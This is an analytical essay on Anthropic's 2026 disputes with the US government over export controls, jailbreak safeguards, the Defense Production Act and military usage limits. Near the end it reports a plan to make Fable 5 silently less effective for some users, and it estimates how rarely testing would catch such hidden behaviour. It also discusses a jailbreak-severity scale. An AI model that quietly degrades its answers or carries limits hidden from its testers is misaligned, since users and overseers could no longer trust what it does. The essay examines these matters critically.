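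The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or weights. The department had previously said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such use isn't an export. Mayer Brown pointed out that Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests existing law doesn't cover it.

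The government can answer that a foreign developer could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the replies, a process called distillation, so access may eventually give away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct human-readable source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build cyberweapons. He considered the order's legal basis plausible, and stronger than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But his argument supports a ban on particular outputs better than a ban on all foreign use.

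Officials may also have skipped a legally required step. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency process that the export law requires for emerging technologies. Their letter of twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

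Anthropic didn't test any of this in court, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging agency action, so a company has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. Anthropic had won an injunction against the Pentagon's penalties 17 days after suing, but it couldn't assume that another judge would act as quickly, and it needed to restore its product.

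### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic protested publicly that recalling a product because of one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The government had not ordered the company to keep quiet, so customers and Congress knew within hours what had happened and what Anthropic thought of it.

By June 18 the company and the White House were reportedly drafting a framework for judging such risks. Officials wanted Anthropic to test its own models, fix every jailbreak and report its findings before a release, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*. Anthropic maintained that nobody could fix every jailbreak, since no known safeguard blocks every possible jailbreak prompt.

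Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the substitute the company offered, a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary users. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

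Anthropic also proposed replacing the demand for perfection with a severity scale. Its draft, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores a jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work. A method that let beginners attack many systems with one widely known prompt would score high on all four. With agreed scores, a government could say in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model.

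Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" but kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, but Mythos 5 was initially available only to approved US organisations.

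In the June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own list, Anthropic went further and promised designated agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly and to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

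Anthropic compromised little on principle by making these promises. It had let government partners test its models before release for nearly two years, and none of the published commitments touched its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the government now sets the conditions. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The Commerce Department can decide for itself whether Anthropic has broken the terms, whereas in the Pentagon talks Anthropic couldn't tell whether its customer was keeping to them.

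Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The substitute measure probably did the most to end the order, since it dealt with the jailbreak that had prompted the order. Public criticism and the customer's lawsuit may have made a long shutdown less attractive to officials, but nobody outside the talks can separate these effects. The administration also had its own reason to settle, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI products.

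### A voluntary framework, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had set out a voluntary system in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to work out how to measure a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. Trump also wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

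OpenAI was the next company to release a leading model. On June 26 it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". CAISI did further testing, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to everyone on July 9.

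Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had also called its restrictions voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

Critics on both the left and the right argue that this is licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* pointed out that OpenAI received its request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly called the system "de facto involuntary".

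Some rough arithmetic shows why a developer might treat such a request as an order even if officials mention no penalty. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18. Suppose a developer cares only about lost days. Agreeing to a request means losing 13 days, while refusing means losing 18 if the government responds with an order and none if it doesn't. The developer should agree if it puts the chance of an order above 13/18, or about 72%. But losing a model that customers already use is worse than waiting for a new one. If a day offline is three times as bad as a day's delay, the threshold falls to 13/54, or about 24%.

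The government argues that some models may be dangerous enough to need testing before release, and that two weeks of testing with willing companies is a modest burden. Even the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is about secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers. Under a licensing law, a company would normally know what it has to prove and where it can appeal. A developer that agrees to an unpublished framework has neither protection, though it can insist on a written request, an end date and a record that its consent covers one release only.

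### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to retrain its model?

The June order told Anthropic to stop supplying a model. A safety-focused company can obey that kind of order without crossing a red line, even if it thinks the order is foolish. But the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, lets the government make a company supply something. Willfully disobeying an order under the Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

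How much the government could compel under the Act depends on what it asks for. The simplest order would demand the model the Pentagon already had, without the usage policy, so Anthropic wouldn't have to build anything. Anthropic could object under Commerce Department regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". It could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the rule concerns matters such as price and credit, and that the president's separate power to allocate services on his own conditions overrides a seller's preferences. No court has decided this question for an AI model.

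An order to switch off filters would go further, because the company would have to change the service it runs. An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain requests would go further still. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that it has never sold a model without those refusals. Anthropic would have a weaker argument because it already trains the Claude Gov models separately, so officials could describe the retrained model as another custom version.

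The government has used the Act ambitiously before. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors, which had never sold ventilators, to make them. But the company was already preparing to do so with a ventilator manufacturer, so nobody asked a court whether the Act can force a company to make something new. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models, but that is a much smaller demand than making a company rebuild its product.

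Forced retraining would also revive Apple's argument about compelled speech. Developers write documents describing the values they want a model to have, then train the model to follow them. Frazier (2026) argued in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating what those documents contain raises First Amendment problems. A government lawyer could answer that the Pentagon wants a working tool and doesn't care what opinions the company expresses. That answer is fairly strong if the order concerns a filter that blocks satellite images by mistake, but weaker if the company has to train a model to treat the surveillance of Americans as acceptable.

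A company facing such an order would probably do best to offer a narrower substitute, as Anthropic did in June. If the Pentagon needed a model that never refuses to help with missile defence, for instance, the company could train and test that exception and keep its other restrictions. It should make the offer before officials publicly demand the removal of every safeguard.

Retraining also depends on people with rare skills. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts and orders, but it excludes employment contracts. The government might therefore be able to order a company to retrain its model, but it couldn't use that power to stop the engineers from resigning.

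## What did refusing cost Anthropic, and what influence did it keep?

Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation over the Defense Production Act, so Anthropic never had to supply a version of Claude without its two limits. Instead, it began losing business within hours. On February 27, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff received internal instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and remove it from subcontracts. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within days, and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

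### What people expected the refusal to cost

Anthropic told the court that if all the penalties stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent. It also expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's order to contractors, taken literally, would also have stopped Nvidia, which does business with the US military, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

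Anthropic described the danger very differently to its customers. Before the formal designation letter arrived, it assured them that a designation could legally cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. After the letter arrived, it repeated that even military contractors could keep using Claude for unrelated work.

The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic's forecast to the court assumed that Hegseth's order would stand as written, while its messages to customers described what the law allowed. But Anthropic also had a reason to stress its potential losses when asking a judge for urgent help, and to play down the danger when trying to keep its customers.

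### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, so even the full $200 million of the lost Pentagon agreement equaled about 26 hours of revenue.

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. In mid-June, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). In September, it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to a BBC report relayed by the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), officials had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that deadline because Claude was built into several systems. The difficulty of switching, which had looked like Anthropic's main source of bargaining power,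 delayed the Pentagon's departure but didn't prevent it.

The dispute also worried customers who had nothing to do with weapons. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the penalties, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Many defence contractors looked into dropping Claude before Lin suspended the penalties in late March. Investors asked questions too, and 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

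These are real losses, but the worst forecast depended on penalties that a court blocked after four weeks. The defence revenue forecast may have been more accurate. Anthropic has lost the Pentagon's business, and since the appeals court's September decision, contractors can't count on using Claude in their Pentagon work. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) called that decision a victory for the president and the Pentagon. The "multiple billions" forecast depended much more on Hegseth's order to contractors, which is no longer in force.

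Anthropic hasn't published a total cost. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that the harm has happened.

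### Why the company's growth doesn't settle the question

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. On November 19 the company sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). The first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Its valuation in February, when Hegseth made his threat, was $380 billion, according to *In its fight with the Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026).

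Refusing clearly didn't ruin the company. But calculating what the refusal cost would require knowing how much Anthropic would have earned if it had signed. Demand for AI was growing so fast that even a large loss would be hard to see. For example, third-quarter revenue was about 47% higher than second-quarter revenue. If the dispute had cost the company $1 billion in the third quarter, growth without the dispute would have been about 56%, but an outsider would have seen only the 47% increase.

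The slowdown also doesn't show that the refusal did serious harm. Growth fell sharply from about 144% in the second quarter, but there are several other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed models that users disliked, a strong competing model from OpenAI, problems with how Fable handles customers' data and possibly a seasonal dip in use. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may also have made some customers cautious.

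The total could also include gains from the refusal. Some people boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, and some of them may have moved to Claude. Companies that worry about surveillance may have liked a supplier that turned down a powerful customer. A better test would compare spending on Claude by customers with Pentagon contracts and by similar customers without them, before and after February 27. If the contractors' spending grew more slowly, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of what the penalties cost, although it would miss any customers that the refusal attracted.

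The share price has the same limitation. Investors bought the stock after Anthropic had described the Pentagon dispute in its prospectus, so they evidently didn't expect the dispute to be fatal to the company. But they might have paid more if Anthropic had been on good terms with the government.

### The government's interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were asking for Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. On April 7, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, the company announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, which includes finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. It later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

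On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news reports said that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports were right, one part of the Pentagon was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing the company's products.

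Lin treated this as evidence against the government. Its lawyers had not explained why officials would want to work on sensitive projects with a company they considered an intolerable security risk. A possible explanation is that using a model to look for flaws in software is less risky than building it into a weapons system, but that would have been an argument for a narrower penalty from the start.

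The timing suggests that Anthropic did not earn this attention by refusing. Agencies were cutting Claude off in the days after the refusal. They came back when Anthropic had a new model with unusual abilities, and after Lin's March injunction had freed them to use the company's products.

In June officials were just as keen to examine OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before release, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause. The government's interest in Anthropic therefore probably didn't depend on the company's refusal. Officials may also have worried about Mythos as much as they wanted it. Two months after the White House talks, the Commerce Department used export controls against a later version.

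Anthropic's bargaining probably helped a little. The company briefed officials early, offered free work and kept supplying the Pentagon during the changeover, so relations never broke down completely and agencies could still deal with it in April. Officials might have been less willing to work with a company that had an equally good model but had shut off its service in February. But there is no sign that the bargaining won any new limits on government use. Defensive cybersecurity doesn't involve mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so officials could use Mythos for it without conceding anything on either.

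Access to officials also didn't protect Anthropic from later attacks. In September Trump mocked Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That month a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, wrote that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company. When a government is divided, a supplier shut out by one department can still talk to officials elsewhere, but a friendly conversation with one department doesn't guarantee how another will behave.

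### Did the Pentagon change what it does?

Anthropic wanted influence over how the government uses AI. There is little sign that it changed the Pentagon's position on the two disputed uses. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction came before the refusal, and the agreements announced in May with eight other companies still allow "lawful operational use". Anthropic no longer has a contract under which it could object.

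Anthropic's public refusal had its clearest effect on OpenAI's contract. It probably made OpenAI's March amendment on surveillance more likely, because people who had followed the refusal knew what to look for in OpenAI's wording. A quiet refusal could hardly have had that effect. But Google's later contract appears to be weaker, so the improvement didn't become an industry standard.

Contract language also doesn't show what the Pentagon actually does. The Pentagon said in February that it had no immediate plans for either mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If it still does neither, the reason could be the public argument, the law, technical difficulty or a lack of interest from the start. If it has begun doing either in secret, outsiders may not learn of it for years. They therefore can't currently tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented such a use or pushed the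 work to a less careful supplier.

### Did the refusal make Anthropic more credible?

Kahn reported before the deadline that some commentators expected staff to resign if Anthropic dropped its limits. He also quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who suggested that Anthropic might worry about setting a bad example for future models by giving in. New versions of Claude learn about Claude partly from news articles and social media.

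Because Anthropic refused, nobody found out how many people would have left if it had agreed. Rivals' employees backed it in court, and Kahn reported that Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, thought companies would take the designation as a warning that they could lose their business over political disagreement. But criticism of the government doesn't necessarily show trust in Anthropic, since someone can think the penalty was outrageous and still doubt the company's safety promises.

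Decisions in which people give something up would be better evidence. One could check whether researchers accepted Anthropic's job offers more often after February, or left less often, and compare those changes with changes at other laboratories. A poll that asked the same people about several AI companies before and after the refusal would help too.

Customer numbers are somewhat weaker evidence. By early June Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026), and businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue. PitchBook also estimated that a typical group of existing customers was spending at least 40% more than a year earlier, even after accounting for those that had left, so there was no mass departure. But most of these customers presumably stayed because Claude was useful, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

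The refusal weakens one common criticism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of warning about extreme dangers to win regulations that only a few large companies could afford to follow. A company that wanted only this advantage would have had little reason to risk billions of dollars over two clauses in a defence contract. A sceptic could answer that the contract was tiny and that a reputation for principle is good for sales. That answer is easier to give now than in February, when Anthropic couldn't know that Lin would suspend the penalties.

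### A different promise, changed in the same week

In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic weakened one of its safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. According to Kahn, Anthropic promised in the old version never to train a model unless it could guarantee that it had adequate safety controls in place. The new version replaces that promise with a commitment to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic also says it will delay a model if it believes both that it has a clear lead over its competitors and that the model presents a significant risk of catastrophe.

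Kahn took this as a sign that Anthropic sometimes puts commercial needs ahead of principle. He also pointed to an earlier compromise. In 2025, the company faced possible damages of tens of billions of dollars for training Claude on pirated books, and it settled for $1.5 billion.

The change matters for credibility because the old promise applied whatever anyone else did, while the new one depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its lead and the danger, and outsiders have few ways to check either. The condition about a clear lead may also rarely be met. The pressure to cut corners is greatest when several laboratories are close together, but then none of them has a clear lead, so the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to wait.

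Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's head of research, answered that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead." This is a serious argument, because if one laboratory stops and the others continue, the dangerous model will still be built, possibly by a less careful company.

But the Pentagon could have used the same argument against Anthropic's red lines. xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use", so Anthropic couldn't keep AI out of surveillance or weapons by refusing. To defend both decisions, Anthropic has to say that the two promises serve different purposes. Pausing a dangerous model is mainly meant to prevent a disaster, and a pause by one company may not do that. A red line also keeps the company from taking part in something it thinks wrong, or from selling a product for a job it can't do safely, even if a rival takes the work. Amodei's statement about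 autonomous weapons fits that distinction, since he argued mainly that current models weren't reliable enough.

An outsider should probably treat both events as evidence about Anthropic's sincerity. In the invented example used earlier, seeing a company hold its red line raised the chance that it was sincere from 60% to about 88%. Suppose that 40% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would drop a promise like the one in the old policy when competition intensified. Learning that Anthropic had dropped it would lower the estimate from 88% to about 78%. On these numbers the refusal is still the stronger evidence, because insincere companies would have been far less likely than sincere ones to refuse the Pentagon. Someone who thinks a sincere company would almost never have changed the policy should lower the estimate much further.

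Anthropic later took the kind of costly step that its February policy no longer required. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as saying that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic can still decide not to delay the model after that, even if its safety controls aren't ready, which the old promise would not have allowed.

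## Should a private company set conditions on an elected government?

In February 2026, Anthropic's executives kept two limits on the military's use of Claude and loosened one of the company's safety promises. Voters had no say in either decision. The government's most serious objection to conditional cooperation is about who should set the limits, so it would apply even if the limits were sensible.

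### Accountability, vetoes and the law

Citizens who think the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are reckless can vote against the president who appointed Hegseth, or press Congress to overrule him, but they can't vote Amodei out. Thayer, whose America First Policy Institute backed the Pentagon in court, argued that the officials most accountable to the public, not profit-seeking corporations, should set the terms of war.

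Thayer objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Hegseth had also talked of a veto in February, and in June the White House turned the complaint into policy with a national security memorandum. The memorandum, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, directs agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

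Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued that even simple limits turn into military policy once somebody has to interpret them. If a supplier allows autonomous systems only for defence, somebody has to decide whether defence includes protecting a ship that is taking part in an attack, or stationing a carrier group near a country that considers it a threat. If the supplier has a say in this, its executives are making decisions that voters elected others to make.

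The Pentagon also points out that the law already limits what it can do. An official who orders illegal surveillance breaks the law whatever the contract says. A supplier's extra limit therefore matters only for actions that elected lawmakers have allowed, or at least haven't forbidden.

This is a strong case, but "veto" is a misleading word for a limit both sides agreed to in advance. Officials in the same administration signed the July 2025 agreement while both of Anthropic's bans were in force, and they were free to let it expire. Hegseth, an appointed official, introduced the "any lawful use" policy, and Congress has never voted to require such a clause.

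If only one company has an adequate model, its ban on a military use in effect decides what the military can do, whereas if three suppliers have equally good models, the Pentagon can go to a competitor. A condition is therefore hardest to justify when the supplier has the most bargaining power. This is a problem for the idea that AI companies should set shared conditions, because those conditions would work by leaving the government without an alternative.

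### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, agrees with Luckey about democracy but makes a harsher argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He thinks international law has little force because nobody stronger than the states themselves can enforce it. Nuclear weapons constrain even the United States, which could bomb Iran but would hesitate to bomb North Korea. Amodei has compared AI with nuclear weapons, and in January he likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If Amodei's comparison is right, Thompson argues, a company that insists on the final say over its models is building a power that could rival the US military, and no state will tolerate that. He concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

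Thompson doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he thought Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond the law. In a later interview, he presented the argument as a description of how power works, not an endorsement of the Pentagon, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026). But in the essay he also advises Anthropic to align itself with reality and warns that letting an unelected executive decide how the government uses such powerful technology leads towards despotism.

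The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) replied that Thompson confuses what powerful people will predictably do with what others should accept. That distinction is fair. A shopkeeper may be foolish to refuse a gangster, but the gangster is still in the wrong. But the distinction doesn't show that refusing was wise. Wiblin relied on the courts for that part of his argument, and he recorded his episode the day before Lin issued the injunction he expected. The appeals court has since upheld a separate penalty, so he was only partly right about the courts.

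He also doubted that Thompson had identified the government's motive. Officials who feared private nuclear weapons would presumably propose laws for the whole industry, try to keep AI researchers on their side, and not give OpenAI and xAI looser terms. This argument was convincing in March but is less so now, because in June the administration asked for early access to any developer's most capable models and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Anthropic's products. Officials now seem to worry about the technology itself, though that doesn't explain why they punished one company over a contract in February.

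Neither of Thompson's two outcomes has happened. Anthropic still refuses the clause, and it has since sold shares to the public. Thompson can answer that today's models don't yet rival the military, as he said at the time, but then his argument is little help to a company deciding whether to sign now. Signing wouldn't solve the problem he describes either, because a company that accepts "all lawful uses" still owns the model and employs the people who can build the next one.

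Thompson found better evidence for the government's fears when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the company's plan to make Fable less effective, without disclosing it, for users who asked for help building a competing frontier model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it began openly passing these requests to an older model instead. Thompson concluded that Anthropic had shown it could and would silently alter its models to achieve its policy goals, which was what the Pentagon said it feared.

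The episode doesn't show that Anthropic could do the same to a Claude model already running on a military network, because Anthropic can't reach it there. Anthropic also announced the plan publicly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. But a future military model could arrive with such behaviour built in, and ordinary testing might miss it. If a hidden limit affects 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 26% chance of including an affected request, and the tester would still have to notice that the answer was worse than it should be. A company that wants officials to trust its stated limits should therefore avoid secret ones, even in commercial products.

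### Why a supplier might be entitled to set limits

Sellers often refuse to supply a product for a particular purpose, even a lawful one. Since 2016 Pfizer has restricted sales of several drugs to keep US prisons from using them in executions. State officials still decide whether to execute, and they can look for other drugs or methods. Wiblin argued that people in a democracy should be free to turn down work they think is wrong, and that undemocratic states are the ones that don't let people refuse.

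That is a good reply to the penalties but a weaker one to Thayer, who already accepts that a company may decline the work. Thayer objects to a supplier that takes the work, lets soldiers come to rely on it and keeps its limits. Wiblin answered that Anthropic's contract didn't let it cut the military off suddenly. He also accepted that the Pentagon might reasonably prefer a supplier that was easier to work with. On the contract itself, the two men are closer than the public argument suggests, since both would let the company say no and the Pentagon buy elsewhere.

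Developers also have a reason to set limits because they know their own products. The Internet Governance Project argued that companies understand their systems in more detail than governments do and have strong incentives to learn about the risks. A developer can therefore warn that a model is too unreliable to choose targets, much as a manufacturer states the maximum load for a crane. The group also expected loose terms to make people defer to AI systems, and noted that police who relied too heavily on facial recognition have arrested the wrong people. But technical knowledge can't justify the surveillance ban, because knowing how well Claude can analyse location records doesn't make Anthropic an authority on how closely a government should watch its citizens.

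For surveillance, the company has to argue that the law hasn't caught up with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst needs two hours to work out from purchased records where one person lives, works and worships. Doing that for a million people would take two million hours, or more than 1,000 analysts working for a year. If a model can do it for ten cents a person, the job costs $100,000. Lawmakers never had to decide whether to allow this, because it was too expensive to do. Even Thompson agrees that many supposed safeguards were just the effort that surveillance used to take.

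Thompson proposes new legislation. Until Congress decides, a private limit can preserve the existing situation, but this justification is temporary. If Congress debates a ban and rejects it, the company can no longer say that the law is lagging. It can still refuse the work on grounds of conscience, but it can't claim to be protecting the legislature's right to choose.

Refusal can also act as a check on the state. Wiblin suggested that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual barriers because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned shortly before the penalties that punishing a company for principled limits would signal to the industry that "responsibility is a liability". Contractual barriers are a weak check because a successor can renegotiate or change suppliers, but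 doing so takes time and may attract attention.

Wiblin also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll makes it harder to claim that Anthropic defied the public, but it doesn't give the company a mandate. Anthropic wouldn't drop its red lines if the next poll showed the opposite, so its right to keep them can't come from polls.

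### Did Anthropic ask for government control?

People who worry about AI safety have long wanted governments to oversee AI companies. When many of them sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, the investor Marc Andreessen accused them of reversing their position. Wiblin replied that a person can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes.

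Supporting a power doesn't mean approving every use of it. But the analogy to bribery doesn't quite fit, because taking bribes is a crime and the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses. Someone who wants government oversight also has to expect officials to make some bad decisions within their powers. Otherwise, they support oversight only when the government does what they already wanted.

The charge became harder to answer in June. On the 10th, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted this power limited to those four risks,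 with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, compared the order with Amodei's proposal clause by clause and concluded that Anthropic had got exactly what it requested. The government had blocked a model, a third party (Amazon) had assessed it, and the risk concerned cybersecurity, one of the four risks the proposal listed. Gyges argued that the courts were available to protect the company from favouritism, and that Amodei had had years to propose any other protection he wanted. Gyges has also criticised the administration, calling the Pentagon's earlier treatment of Anthropic a political power grab.

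The comparison is weaker on the details, as the table shows.

| | Amodei's proposal | The June order | The February ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every model above a computing threshold | Two models from one company | One company |
| What the government asks | Whether the model poses one of four risks, judged against known standards | Whether foreign users might misuse the models | Whether the company accepts a contract term |
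| Who assesses the facts | A government agency, or testers it authorises and inspects | The Commerce Department, after a warning from Amazon | The Pentagon, which is also the customer |
| Protection for the company | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | No formal hearing | No formal hearing |

Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells its own AI services, and nobody had authorised it to test models for the government. The department did not publish a standard that Fable 5 had failed. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order called it "a secret letter issued without warning". Even when officials' concern is genuine, pressure on one firm lacks the protections of a general rule, which sets the standard in advance and applies it to rivals too.

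Gyges is still right that safeguards are missing. Amodei writes that there must be protection against arbitrary decisions but doesn't specify any. Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework that month, under which developers would test their models, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. That agency would be part of the same executive branch that had already tried to punish the company. Anyone proposing such an agency should design the right to notice, reasons and appeal as carefully as the power to block, and should consider how the least trustworthy plausible administration would use both.

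The February column also needs a qualification. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction applied to every AI contract, so the demand itself was a general rule, but the threatened penalties singled out Anthropic.

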